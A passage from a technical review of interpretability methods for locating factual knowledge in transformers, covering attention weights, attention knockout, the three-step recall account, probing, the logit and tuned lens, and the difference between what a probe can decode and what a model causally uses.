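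Qwen's early attention effects may occur because attention joins the tokens of a long name. To test this, Choe and colleagues repeated the tracing with 100 sentences whose subjects were a single token. The difference between the model families remained, so joining tokens cannot fully explain it. In all the models they tested, the word after the subject also became more important, perhaps because a one-token name gives the model fewer positions for gathering information.

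Choe and colleagues then compared the models' designs but found no single feature that explained the pattern. Qwen-2.5-1.5B has 336 attention heads and Qwen-2.5-14B has 1,920, yet both show early attention effects, while GPT-2 XL, with 1,200, shows early MLP effects. Llama and Qwen both use grouped-query attention, in which several heads share some of their matrices, and their vocabulary sizes are fairly similar. The researchers suspect that design and training both contribute, but they could not separate the two because the model families differ in both.

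## Attention: reading the weights and blocking the connections

Only attention heads move information between token positions, so any information about the Space Needle that reaches the end of the prompt must have passed through at least one head. The model computes attention weights on every run, so obtaining them requires no extra computation, and they appear to show which words the model relies on.

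A head's output at position *i* is o_i = Σ_j a_ij v_j, where the value vector v_j is x_j · W_OV, the vector the head would add to the residual stream if it gave position *j* all of its weight. The attention weights come from comparing a query vector q_i with the key vector k_j at each position:

a_ij = exp(q_i · k_j) / Σ_l exp(q_i · k_l)

The formula omits a constant that scales the scores.

A large attention weight a_ij means that v_j has a large share in a weighted average. Researchers who read the weights as evidence also take a large weight to mean that much relevant information moved from *j* to *i*, but v_j may contain nothing relevant, and later layers may not use it.

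### Grammatical relations in BERT

Early studies of attention in BERT mostly looked for grammar. In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) treated each of the 144 heads in the smaller version of BERT as a predictor. A head's prediction for a given word was the other word to which it gave the most weight. They compared these predictions with newspaper sentences annotated to link each word to the one it depends on, such as an object to its verb. For each relation, their baseline always chose the word at whichever fixed distance worked best, such as two places to the left.

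In *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?*, Htut, Phang and colleagues (2019) ran a similar test on the larger version of BERT, which has 384 heads, and added a BERT with random weights as a control. The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of the best head for each relation.

| Relation | Clark: best head | Clark: fixed distance | Htut: best head | Htut: fixed distance | Htut: random BERT |
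|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner to noun | 94.3 | 51.7 | 96.3 | 56.7 | 12.6 |
| Direct object to verb | 86.8 | 40.0 | 86.4 | 40.5 | 12.9 |
| Subject to verb | 58.5 | 45.5 | 60.7 | 40.4 | 16.8 |
| Adjective to noun | 75.6 | 68.3 | 84.0 | 78.7 | 11.1 |
| Adverb to the word it modifies | 48.8 | 40.2 | 62.6 | 57.6 | 11.8 |

The best head's score for adjectives is less impressive when compared with a fixed-distance baseline, because an adjective usually stands just before its noun. For direct objects and determiners, however, the best heads did far better than any fixed distance. Choosing the best of several hundred heads inflates the scores somewhat, but the best head in a random network, chosen the same way, scored at most 22 percent on any relation.

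No single head did well at grammar as a whole. The best head Clark and colleagues found linked 34.5 percent of words correctly, compared with 26.3 percent for always choosing the next word. Htut and colleagues built complete sentence trees from the weights of individual heads. These trees were only slightly better than trees that link every word to its neighbour, even though the procedure started from the correct root of each sentence.

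Combining the heads worked much better. Clark and colleagues trained a small classifier on the weights of all 144 heads together with standard word vectors, and it linked 77 percent of words correctly. Word vectors and distances alone gave 58 percent, and attention from a BERT with mostly random weights gave 30 percent. Results like these are the basis for the consensus that linguistic knowledge is spread over many heads. They show that grammar is decodable from attention, in this report's sense of the term, because the classifier had to learn how to combine the heads.

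Lin, Tan and Frank (2019), in *Open Sesame*, measured how easily a distracting noun draws attention away from the right one. In "the cat near the dogs does sleep", the verb form "does" depends on "cat". Their confusion score is

−log₂ (attention to the right noun / attention to all candidate nouns)

The score is 0 if the right noun gets all of this attention and 1 if two nouns share it equally. Average scores for four types of sentence ranged from 0.81 to 0.97, which corresponds to giving the right noun roughly 51 to 57 percent. Scores were lower when the distractor differed from the subject in number or stood inside a relative clause, and they fell in higher layers, so attention did respond to grammar. The preference may look weak because Lin and colleagues averaged over all the heads in each layer, and one specialist head among twelve would barely change that average.

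### Does attention explain a prediction?

The grammar studies examined what heads had learned. Researchers also disputed whether attention weights explain why a model gives a particular answer. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested this mainly on text classifiers, such as models that judge whether a film review is positive. Their firm conclusions concern LSTMs, an older type of network that reads a text word by word. The LSTM models in this dispute had a single attention layer between the LSTM and the final prediction.

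Jain and Wallace found that attention weights often did not correlate with gradient-based measures of a word's importance. They then kept the trained model's parameters fixed and replaced its attention weights, first by shuffling them and later by searching for the most different weights that left the prediction almost unchanged. They found such weights easily, and argued that if quite different weights lead to the same answer, the original ones can't be a faithful explanation of it.

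Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation results convincing but objected to the second experiment. A yes-or-no prediction depends on a single number, and many sets of weights can give the same number. If three words have scores of 2, 1 and 0, the weights (0.5, 0, 0.5) and (0, 1, 0) both give an average of 1. The film reviews averaged 179 tokens, which allows far more such combinations. Jain and Wallace also chose new weights separately for every text, so they had not shown that any trained model would produce them.

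Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore trained a second model to match the first one's predictions while making its attention as different as possible. For each text, the training minimized

difference in predictions − λ · difference in attention

where λ sets how much the second term counts. On all four datasets they used, they obtained models about as accurate as the originals with clearly different attention. The average divergence was between 0.41 and 0.51, on a scale that ends at 0.69. This supports Jain and Wallace's main claim under stricter conditions, although the changes were less extreme than those found one text at a time.

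Other tests showed that learned weights are not arbitrary. Wiegreffe and Pinter used attention weights from different models as fixed weights in a simpler classifier that processes each word in isolation. On film reviews, the classifier's F1 score, a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1, was 0.863 with equal weights and 0.905 with the original LSTM's weights. With weights from the deliberately different model, it was 0.700, lower than with equal weights. One of the four datasets, on anaemia, was an exception, as both sets of learned weights gave almost the same score.

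They also found that some of the classifiers hardly needed attention. Making all the attention weights equal lowered F1 by less than 0.01 on three of six datasets. Researchers can learn little from shuffling the weights in these classifiers, which would have done nearly as well without learning them.

Both sides are partly right. Attention weights contain usable information about which words matter, but they don't identify a unique reason for a prediction, because an equally accurate model can have different weights. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) notes that both positions rest mainly on experiments, and cites later arguments that whether attention explains a prediction depends heavily on the task. Clark and colleagues thought the dispute did not affect their own results, because a head that has learned a grammatical relation is of interest even if the model doesn't always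 use it.

For locating facts, though, it matters whether the model uses the information a head carries. Attention weights work better when combined with other information. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) reports that Serrano and Smith removed words in order of importance and observed how soon the model's decision changed. Multiplying each weight by its gradient ranked the words better than using the weight alone.

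### What a large weight can hide

The head's formula shows why the gradient helps. If L is the model's loss, its slope with respect to one attention weight is

∂L/∂a_ij = (∂L/∂o_i) · v_j

This slope depends on the value vector v_j, which is not part of the attention weight. If v_j is close to zero, a head can put nearly all of its weight on position *j* and still add almost nothing to the residual stream.

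BERT's separator token, which marks the end of a passage, seems to receive a lot of attention without much effect. Clark and colleagues found that it received more than half of all attention in layers 6 to 10, compared with about 1/64 if attention were divided equally. The head that links direct objects to their verbs put most of its weight on the separator whenever the current word was not a noun. A head's weights must add up to 1, so it cannot attend to nothing, and Clark and colleagues suggested that it can attend to the separator with little effect. From layer 5 on, the gradients for attention to the separator were very small, as one would expect if its value vectors were short or pointed in directions that have little effect on later layers.

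The obvious correction is to measure the length of what the head adds:

contribution of *j* to *i* = ‖a_ij v_j‖ = a_ij · ‖v_j‖

*Order in the Court* (2021) credits Kobayashi and colleagues (2020) with taking the size of the transformed vectors into account in this way. In an invented example, suppose a head gives the separator a weight of 0.80 and "Needle" a weight of 0.15. If their value vectors have lengths of 0.1 and 2, their contributions are 0.08 and 0.30. "Needle" contributes almost four times as much as the separator, even though its weight is less than a fifth as large.

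Length is still an incomplete measure, because two long vectors can cancel each other out and a long vector may contain nothing about the fact in question. Even with the correction, the word at a position is a poor guide to what its vector contains, since earlier heads may have copied in information from other positions. After the first few layers, the vector at "city" may also contain information about the Space Needle, so a head in layer 20 that attends to "city" may be collecting information about the subject.

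### Attention knockout

One way around these problems is to block a connection and see whether the answer gets worse. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) did this with GPT-2 XL and GPT-J in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. For each model, they used about 1,200 CounterFact prompts that it completed correctly.

Attention knockout changes the scores from which a head calculates its weights. To stop position *i* from reading position *j*, the experimenter sets the score q_i · k_j to minus infinity. Its exponential is then zero, so the weight a_ij is zero, and the remaining weights grow so that they still add up to 1. If the weights were 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, blocking the first position changes them to 0, 0.6 and 0.4. The experimenter does this for every head in a range of neighbouring layers, nine in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J, and measures how far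 the probability of the answer falls.

Geva and colleagues blocked connections into the final token, where the model makes its prediction. They found two critical stages:

- In the earlier layers, blocking the non-subject tokens, which express the relation, lowered the probability by up to 35 to 45 percent.
- In the middle and upper layers, blocking the subject's tokens lowered it by up to 60 percent.

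Information about the subject reached the final token of the prompt in the same range of layers whether the subject came first in the prompt or later. It came mostly from the last subject token. The prediction usually stayed the same when the final token could attend to no other part of the subject, whereas blocking attention to the last subject token typically reduced the prediction's probability by 50 to 100 percent.

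The 60 percent figure includes a side effect. Blocking the first token of a prompt does considerable damage whatever the word is, and in many prompts the subject comes first. When Geva and colleagues left the first token accessible, blocking the subject lowered the probability by at most 40 percent. For the relation in GPT-J, a steady loss of about 20 percent across layers 5 to 20 shrank to less than 5 percent. The peaks remained in both models, so the order of the two stages did not depend on this effect, but its size shows that blocking a connection can disrupt a model without withholding any relevant fact.

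The range of layers blocked also affects the results. Blocking the relation in one layer of GPT-2 XL made no noticeable difference, perhaps because several layers pass on the same information. Knockout also blocks only direct connections, so information about the Space Needle could still move from "le" to "city" in one layer and from "city" to the final token in another. Geva and colleagues point out that information may also have crossed in earlier layers, and blocking several layers at once reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

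### Recall in three steps

Knockout shows when information about the subject reaches the final token, but not what that information is. To identify it, Geva and colleagues applied the model's output matrix to the vector at the last subject token after each layer and looked at the 50 highest-ranked tokens. For "Iron Man", GPT-2 XL's list included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". Leaving out common words, they measured the share of these tokens that appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs mentioning the subject. It rose through the layers to almost 50 percent, much higher than at other positions.

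The measure detects words related to the subject, even if they don't reflect correct facts about it. The list for Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, contained "Indonesia" and "Jakarta" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok". A high share therefore means that the vector has gained many associations with the subject, some of them false.

To find the source of these associations, Geva and colleagues set sublayer outputs at the last subject token to zero, ten layers at a time. Removing early MLP sublayers reduced the share of related words at layer 40 by about 88 percent on average, while removing attention sublayers reduced it by less than 30 percent. Like causal tracing, this experiment indicates that MLP sublayers are important at this position, but it indicates a larger role for the early ones.

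Geva and colleagues last examined how the model picks out one attribute from so many. At the final token, they checked whether the top-ranked token of each attention sublayer's output was the model's eventual answer, and they called such a match an extraction event. In GPT-2 XL, attention sublayers produced an extraction event in at least one layer for 68.2 percent of prompts, compared with 31.3 percent for MLP sublayers. In GPT-J, the figures were 76.7 and 41 percent.

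Several further results support the idea that these sublayers select the answer from the subject's vector:

- Blocking attention to the subject lowered the rate in GPT-2 XL from 68.2 to 30.2 percent, and blocking the other tokens lowered it to 31.5 percent. Extraction therefore seems to need both the subject and the relation.
- At an extraction event, the answer was ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's own vector. Attention raised it to first place, so it did more than copy the subject's highest-ranked token.
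- Giving the later attention sublayers an early version of the subject's vector lowered the rate by up to 50 percent. The same replacement at other positions had a weaker effect.

From these results, Geva and colleagues proposed that recall has three steps. Early MLP sublayers add many attributes of the subject to the vector at its last token. Attention passes the relation to the final token. In higher layers, attention heads at the final token use the relation to extract the matching attribute from the subject's vector. For the Space Needle, the vector at "le" would represent towers, tourism and Seattle, and a later head would extract Seattle because the relation in the prompt links the subject to a city.

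The account fits most of the prompts, but for almost a third of them no attention sublayer in GPT-2 XL had the answer as its top token. In those cases, several sublayers may each promote the answer a little. For 30.2 percent of prompts, an extraction event occurred even with the subject blocked. In some of these, the subject's information may have arrived through other positions, and in others the relation alone may have been enough for a good guess. Later experiments with newly learned facts, described in the previous section, showed that the final token can also retrieve a fact that the subject's vector does not contain.

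Attention knockout is both an attention-based and a causal method, because it intervenes on the model by blocking attention connections. Its evidence is of the same kind as that from ablation or activation patching and is open to the same objections, since another path may compensate for a blocked connection. Unlike causal tracing, knockout tests whether the model can still produce the answer without a particular route, so it locates where information is transferred rather than where it is stored.

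### Facts in the weights of attention heads

Attention heads may store part of a fact themselves, although in this account they seem only to retrieve what the MLP sublayers have supplied. A head's weight matrix W_OV could, for example, map a vector for "Korea" to one that favours "Seoul".

Geva and colleagues looked for such pairs directly in the weights. With E as the matrix whose columns are the word embeddings, they calculated

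G = Eᵀ · W_OV · E

for each head. Each row of G belongs to one input token and ranks the whole vocabulary by how strongly the head would promote each word after reading that token. In 30.2 percent of the extraction events in GPT-2 XL and 39.3 percent in GPT-J, the answer was among the top ten words for one of the subject's tokens in some head. The pairs in GPT-2 XL came from 150 heads, mostly in the upper half of the model. The heads that extracted answers most often each contained hundreds of pairs, including Finland with "Finnish" and Korea with "Seoul".

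Some of the pairs look more like clues from names than facts about a subject. One head linked "Sven" with "Swedish", "Norwegian" and "Danish", and another linked "van" with "Dutch". Such associations help a model predict a person's nationality from the name alone. The calculation also uses the embeddings of isolated tokens, whereas in a real run the head receives vectors that many layers have already changed. The results show that heads can contain associations between words, but the calculation may miss some associations, and those it finds may not have produced the model's answer.

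In *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, Yu and Ananiadou measured how much heads and MLP sublayers contribute to answers of six types in GPT-2 Large and Llama-7B. If h is the residual stream at the final token before a component adds its vector v, the component's score for the answer w is

score = log p(w | h + v) − log p(w | h)

where p is the probability obtained by applying the output matrix at that point. Using logarithms makes a rise from 0.01 to 0.02 count as much as one from 0.4 to 0.8. This gives components in the middle of the upper layers a better chance of being noticed, because the answer's probability is often still low there.

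They applied the same score to individual neurons, including "attention neurons", which are single columns of a head's output matrix. The table gives the total over all neurons in Llama-7B.

| Type of answer | Attention | MLP |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 6.7 | 2.5 |
| Capital | 5.5 | 5.1 |
| Country | 6.9 | 3.6 |
| Colour | 4.0 | 4.9 |
| Number | 2.4 | 6.5 |
| Month | 5.4 | 2.8 |

Which kind of sublayer contributes more depends on the kind of knowledge. Attention contributed much more for languages and countries, while MLP sublayers contributed much more for numbers. Many experiments use mostly geographical facts, so they may overstate the role of attention for other kinds of knowledge.

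Related types of answer also shared heads. Yu and Ananiadou set the top 1 percent of heads for each type to zero (7 heads in GPT-2 Large and 10 in Llama-7B). The probability of the correct answer fell by 53.3 percent in GPT-2 Large and 48.2 percent in Llama-7B, but by less than 10 percent for unrelated types. These heads are specific to a category, such as places, but the test does not show that any is specific to one fact.

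Yu and Ananiadou chose a smaller set of components, 200 attention neurons and 100 MLP neurons, separately for each sentence. Setting them to zero reduced the answer's probability by more than 99 percent in both models, while removing the same number at random had almost no effect. The large drop is less surprising because they had picked the neurons that did most to promote that answer.

The score also counts only what a component adds directly at the final token. Yu and Ananiadou therefore searched for "query neurons", which help activate the high-scoring ones. For the high-scoring attention neurons, these were mostly MLP neurons in lower and middle layers. Setting 1,000 of them to zero lowered the probability by about 95 percent, compared with 1.1 percent for random neurons. The heads that deliver an answer depend heavily on earlier MLP sublayers, as the three-step account predicts, so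 a high score alone cannot show whether a head supplied the fact or passed on what it received.

### How the heads change during training

If particular heads store particular facts, one might expect them to keep their roles once a model has learned those facts. In *Time Course MechInterp*, Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) compared the heads of OLMo-7B at 40 points in its training with those of the finished model. They used 160 facts from ten relations and traced each output token back through the network, keeping only the connections whose contribution exceeded a threshold. They counted a head as active if it appeared often enough in the resulting circuits.

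The number of active heads rose from 113 to 423 out of 1,024. Most of the early ones were general heads, which took part in predicting all kinds of tokens. The number of general heads grew from 94 to 233, and the number of answer-specific heads, which appeared only for particular facts, grew from 11 to 99.

The answer-specific heads were the least stable. From one snapshot to the next, a head kept this role with a probability of only 0.48, compared with 0.95 for a general head. The model's answers were apparently more stable than the set of heads involved in producing them, since the model had learned many of the facts early on. It gave the right first token for 80 percent of the location facts by the fifth snapshot, and for 80 percent of the facts about people's names by the fourteenth.

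Part of this turnover may come from how the heads are classified. Each relation has only 12 to 20 facts, and a head that appears for more than 10 percent of them, on average, is assigned to the whole relation. With one-token answers, a head that appears for one fact is therefore answer-specific, but usually loses that label if it appears for a second. Hakimi and colleagues also report an overlap of only 0.2 between the answer-specific heads of the last snapshot and those of the finished model, where 1 means identical sets. But training continued from 838 billion tokens to about 2.7 trillion between the two.

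The MLP sublayers appeared much steadier than the heads, and most kept a general role. Hakimi and colleagues caution against drawing strong conclusions from this contrast, because they used a threshold of 0.9 for MLP sublayers and 0.1 for heads, and treated each MLP sublayer as a single unit although it contains thousands of neurons. Individual neurons could change roles as often as the heads did without changing the sublayer's label.

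## Layer by layer: probes and early readouts

Attribution, causal tracing and attention knockout all measure how much an answer depends on some part of the model. Layer-wise methods measure at which layer a piece of information first becomes readable, and how readable it stays in later layers. To measure this with probes, researchers freeze the model's parameters, run the model on prompts, and save the activations at a chosen token position after every layer. They then train a separate probe for each layer on some of the examples, test it on the rest, and plot accuracy against depth.

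The simplest probe is linear. For landmarks and cities, it would compute

p = softmax(A · h + b)

where h is the vector at the last subject token, and A and b contain learned numbers for each city. Since every sublayer adds to the residual stream, a probe at layer 20 can succeed because of something that layer 5 wrote. The height of the curve reflects everything that has accumulated at that position, so it says little about what layer 20 itself contributed.

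### BERT's layers on the LAMA facts

Petroni and colleagues read BERT's answers only from its last layer. Wallat, Singh and Anand (2020), in *BERTnesia*, tested all 12 layers of the smaller BERT on the same LAMA facts. BERT uses a small network called a decoding head to turn the vector at the masked position into a word, and the original head works only with vectors from the last layer. Wallat and colleagues therefore trained a new head for each layer while keeping BERT frozen. They started each head from the original head's parameters and trained it on Wikipedia passages with 15 percent of the tokens masked. Each head had about 24 million parameters, most of them in the matrix that scores the 30,000 vocabulary entries.

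They measured how often the right word ranked first, and found that this share rose steadily with depth, and much faster after layer 8. The pattern varied by relation. In T-REx, the part of LAMA based on Wikidata, accuracy roughly doubled in the last layer for about 15 percent of relations. The official language of a country was readable only in the last two layers, accuracy for "member of" fell towards the last layer, and diplomatic relations were not readable at any layer.

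Some facts were also easier to read from earlier layers than from the last one. For "Rocky Balboa was born in ___", the right answer, Philadelphia, ranked first at layer 10 but 26th at the last layer. Of the facts that at least one layer got right, the last layer missed 18 percent in T-REx and about 33 percent in the other three parts of LAMA. Wallat and colleagues concluded that testing only the last layer underestimates how much factual knowledge BERT stores.

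That conclusion needs a correction for luck, because twelve heads have twelve chances to guess the right word. Suppose two layers each answer 30 percent of questions correctly, independently of each other. Together they answer 51 percent, so the last layer appears to have lost 41 percent of those facts, even though it does as well as the other layer. The rising curve avoids this problem because it shows each layer's score separately. But it favours the last layers, as Wallat and colleagues point out, because BERT's training prepared them to fill in masked words, which is also the test.

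They repeated the experiment on versions of BERT trained further for other tasks. All gave similar results up to layer 6 and then diverged. In a version trained to answer questions, an intermediate layer did better than the last one for 43 percent of the T-REx relations, compared with 7 percent in the original BERT and 2 percent in a version trained to rank search results. Across the models, intermediate layers contributed 17 to 60 percent of the knowledge found. *BERTnesia* (2021), the longer version of the paper, gives the same range. Further training thus changed mainly what the upper layers express, and a low score in those layers does not mean that the model has lost the fact.

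### Why probes and knowledge neurons can point to different layers

In BERT, the LAMA curve is highest in the layers near the top, where most of Dai and colleagues' knowledge neurons are. Probes on newer models often peak in the middle layers. *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (2026) describes linear probes that predict, before the model generates any tokens, whether it knows the answer to a question. Their score is the AUC, the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen known question above a randomly chosen unknown one, so guessing gives 0.5.

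| Model | Best layer | Relative depth | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16 of 32 | 50% | 0.953 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 33 of 48 | 69% | 0.923 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 39 of 60 | 65% | 0.890 |

Question length alone gave at most 0.58 and the subject's popularity at most 0.60, so the probes did not depend only on these two cues. The curves level off after the middle of the network, so the exact peak is less meaningful. The "unknown" questions were ones the model never got right in eight attempts, and questions it sometimes gets right would be harder to classify.

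Probe accuracy can peak in the middle layers even when attribution finds knowledge neurons in the top layers, because the two methods measure different things. A probe reads the whole residual stream, including everything earlier layers wrote, whereas an attribution score measures how much one neuron affects the answer's probability. Suppose the city is fully readable at layer 16 and neurons in layer 30 raise its logit from 5 to 9. Probe accuracy does not improve after layer 16, but the layer-30 neurons receive high attribution scores.

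The methods also often use different token positions. Dai and colleagues scored neurons at the masked position, where BERT predicts the missing word. A probe at the subject's last token reads information before attention has carried it to the position where the model answers, so it would normally peak at an earlier layer.

The layer also depends on which part of the fact one looks for. In *Finding patterns in Knowledge Attribution for Transformers*, Juneja and Agarwal (2022) applied Dai and colleagues' attribution method to a 12-layer multilingual BERT and attributed most factual knowledge to layer 6 and above. Layers 6 to 9 mainly handled the relation, and the last few layers refined this into the correct answer. The cumulative stream cannot explain this difference, because the method does not use a probe. For "The capital of Ireland is ___", the model would first represent that the sentence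 needs a capital and later that the capital is Dublin. A study that looks for the fact as a whole can place it in either range, depending on whether its measure responds to the relation or to the object.

### Reading a layer with the model's own output matrix

Training a head with 24 million parameters for every layer raises the question of how much the head itself contributes. The logit lens avoids training altogether. The blogger nostalgebraist introduced it in the 2020 post *interpreting GPT*, which applies GPT-2's final output matrix to the vectors from earlier layers. With h_ℓ as the vector after layer ℓ, W as the output matrix and LN as the final rescaling step, the two calculations are

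model's logits = LN(h_ℓ + all later updates) · W

logit lens = LN(h_ℓ) · W

The lens therefore shows what the model would predict if every later layer added nothing.

In GPT-2 XL, the early layers often gave nonsense such as "Garland". The middle layers gave plausible guesses, which the upper layers refined. For instance, after "model with 175", an intermediate guess was "million", although the passage continues with "billion". But when a passage required the model to repeat the rare word "plasma", the word reached the top of the list only in the last few layers. The model must have retained some record of "plasma" before then, in a form the lens did not show. According to the post, the activations probably contain other information that cannot be read as next-word predictions.

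The lens works much less well in some other models. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that for BLOOM and the smallest OPT model, the lens's top prediction was often just the input token in more than half of the layers. In an example from GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens gave no sensible predictions before layer 21.

The logit lens also systematically favours certain words. To measure this bias, Belrose and colleagues averaged each word's probability over a large amount of text, once using the lens and once using the model's final output. In most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the two averages differed by 4 to 5 bits of KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. A difference of 4 bits means that the lens gives words about a sixteenth of the probability the model gives them, on a geometric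 average weighted by the model's probabilities. By the same measure, the final outputs of two Pythia models, with 160 million and 12 billion parameters, differed by only 0.0068 bits.

One cause of the bias is that later layers' updates do not average out to zero, so leaving them out removes a constant that the output matrix normally relies on. Another is that the same feature may point in different directions in different layers. The tuned lens corrects for both with a small learned map for each layer:

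tuned lens(h_ℓ) = LN(A_ℓ · h_ℓ + b_ℓ) · W

The vector b_ℓ stands in for the missing average update, and the matrix A_ℓ maps the layer's directions to those of the final layer. Belrose and colleagues trained both to minimize the KL divergence between the lens's prediction and the model's final output, and kept the model's own output matrix. For 768-number vectors, as in the smaller BERT, this map has about 590,000 parameters, a fortieth of the number in one of Wallat and colleagues' heads.

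The tuned lens had much less bias than the logit lens, and its predictions were better in all the models tested. Because the map is trained to match the model's own output, it isn't trained to produce correct answers that the model doesn't give. But it can predict an answer before the model has retrieved the relevant fact. For example, an early vector might reflect only that a person's name looks Italian, and the map can learn that such vectors usually lead to "Italian". Belrose and colleagues partly addressed this concern by finding the directions that most influenced the lens and removing them from the model's activations. Removing them tended to have a disproportionately large effect on the model's output too. This is evidence that the lens detects features the model uses, but it doesn't show that the model uses them to retrieve a particular fact in a particular layer.

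### When the probe learns the task

Cao and colleagues name as the main weakness of probing that a good result may belong to the trained probe instead of the model. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. Their real task was to label each word with its part of speech, using 45 labels. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, so that "cat" might always count as a preposition. Nothing about grammar helps with these labels, and a probe can only succeed by recognizing each word and memorizing its label. They defined

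selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

They tested probes on ELMo, a 2018 language model built from LSTMs. The table compares linear probes with probes that have one hidden layer.

| Probe | ELMo layer | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| 1,000 hidden units | 1 | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| 10 hidden units | 1 | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
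| Linear | 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

The large probe gained 0.1 points on the real task and 21.6 on the control task, so its extra capacity went almost entirely into memorizing. More important for localization, layer 1 has higher accuracy but lower selectivity than layer 2. Layer 1 may do slightly better only because its vectors make it easier to tell words apart. A curve of accuracy alone can therefore put the peak in the wrong layer.

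*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticizes control tasks for always giving a word like "love" the same label, although it can be a noun or a verb. It argues that the tasks therefore don't resemble natural language and mostly reward memorization. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) introduces a probe that scored 74.48 percent on a control task. That score would make it the least selective of the probes compared, but other tests in the paper suggested the opposite, so the paper questions the assumption that only the probe can learn random labels. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to describe the labels given the activations, and argues that this measure doesn't require adjusting the probe's size by hand.

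Control tasks are also hard to transfer from grammar to facts. In grammar experiments, the same words occur in the training and test sentences, so a probe can do well on the control task by memorizing each word's random label. In a good test of factual knowledge, such as which city a landmark is in, every landmark in the test set is new to the probe. If an experimenter assigned random cities to landmarks, the probe could only guess for the new ones, and the control would not measure its capacity. The greater danger with facts is that the probe learns a general rule, such as guessing a nationality from the spelling of a surname. Better controls would be a probe that receives only the name, or one trained on a model with random weights.

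### Depth or token position

Layer curves for different kinds of information often look like a sequence of processing steps. *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019) reported this sequence in BERT: parts of speech, sentence structure, names, the roles of participants in an event, and finally which expressions refer to the same thing.

A 2022 study by Niu and colleagues challenged this kind of result. According to the summary in *When Models Know More Than They Say* (McGovern, Craig and colleagues, 2026), the reported layer effects may be artefacts of token position and training dynamics. Position can produce such an effect because a word's part of speech can often be read from the word itself, whereas linking "she" to a name twenty words earlier requires attention to move information between positions. If the examples for one task involve longer distances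 than those for another, the two tasks' curves can peak at different depths for that reason alone.

McGovern and colleagues' own results show how large the effect of position can be. They trained probes on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to find parallel phrases in the sermons of Augustine. On a ranking measure from 0 to 1, the probes' scores rose from about 0.74 in the first three layers to more than 0.90 from layer 8 on. A baseline that used only the distance between two phrases scored 0.98, better than any probe. Parallel phrases usually stand close together, so the rise may largely reflect how easily position can be read from each layer, rather than how well the upper layers represent rhetorical structure.

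For facts, the remedy is to compare layers at one fixed position while varying the sentence around it. If the prompt always puts "Space Needle" first and the relation after it, the comparison cannot separate the effect of the token's position from the effect of its role as the subject.

### Readable but unused

Even a well-controlled probe shows only that information is decodable, and the model may not use it. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, examined this in tiny models where they knew exactly what information the task required. Their two-layer transformers had to complete sequences such as "([{}])", closing each bracket with the right type, which requires finding the most recent bracket that is still open.

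Sharma and colleagues used probes to read from the activations how deeply the brackets were nested and how far apart two brackets were in the structure. Removing the directions the probes used had almost no effect on accuracy. On the harder versions of the task, removing those for nesting depth did not lower accuracy at all, although the probe's predictions correlated at 0.67 with the true values. Blocking the attention connection to the correct opening bracket lowered accuracy on distant pairs by 0.967 on a scale from 0 to 1, while blocking a random connection lowered it by 0.014.

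The result for attention is clear, but calling the other information unused overstates the finding. In a further experiment, Sharma and colleagues intervened on the queries and keys that determine the attention weights and found that depth and distance help direct attention. Removing the probe's directions may also have left the same information elsewhere in the vector.

*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows how common this problem is. If an activation contains the same value twice, h = (y, y), and the probe reads the first copy, removing that copy leaves (0, y). The old probe fails, but a new one can read y from the second copy without loss, and so can the model. In small models trained on tasks such as tracking whether a string contains an odd number of ones, new probes recovered nearly all of the original accuracy in almost every case, which means the ablation had disrupted one way of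 reading the information without removing it.

Jiang then repeated the procedure, removing one direction, training a new probe and removing that probe's direction too, until linear probes failed or a preset limit was reached. On two of the tasks, the models had lost at most 4.9 percent of their accuracy when one direction was removed. Removing the whole set eliminated between 78 and 98 percent of their above-chance accuracy in nine of ten cases, whereas removing equally many random directions eliminated at most 3.9 percent. The models therefore needed information that had seemed irrelevant when only one direction was removed. One model, however, still solved its task after linear probes could no longer read the relevant value.

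Large models provide further evidence that a probe's direction can differ from the model's computation. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a truth probe in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct after instructing the model to give false verdicts on factual statements. They used a sparse autoencoder to break the probe's direction into features. They then ranked the features by how much they contributed to that direction, and again by how strongly the model's choice between "True" and "False" responded to them. The top 200 features in each ranking had only 22 in common, though this is about nine times the number expected by chance.

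Removing features that ranked high in both lists changed the verdict for 13 percent of statements with 16 features and 27 percent with 54. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe changed 6 percent, and removing random features changed 1 percent. The gap between the first two groups narrowed to 12.2 percent against 8.5 when Tiwari and colleagues chose the features on one half of the statements and tested them on the other. Their ranking for the probe also ignored how active each feature was, so it could include features that rarely occurred. When they took activity into account, removing the probe's features changed 17.6 percent of verdicts. The study is therefore strong evidence against reading causal importance from a probe's weights, but weaker evidence that the information the probe detects plays no part in the answer.

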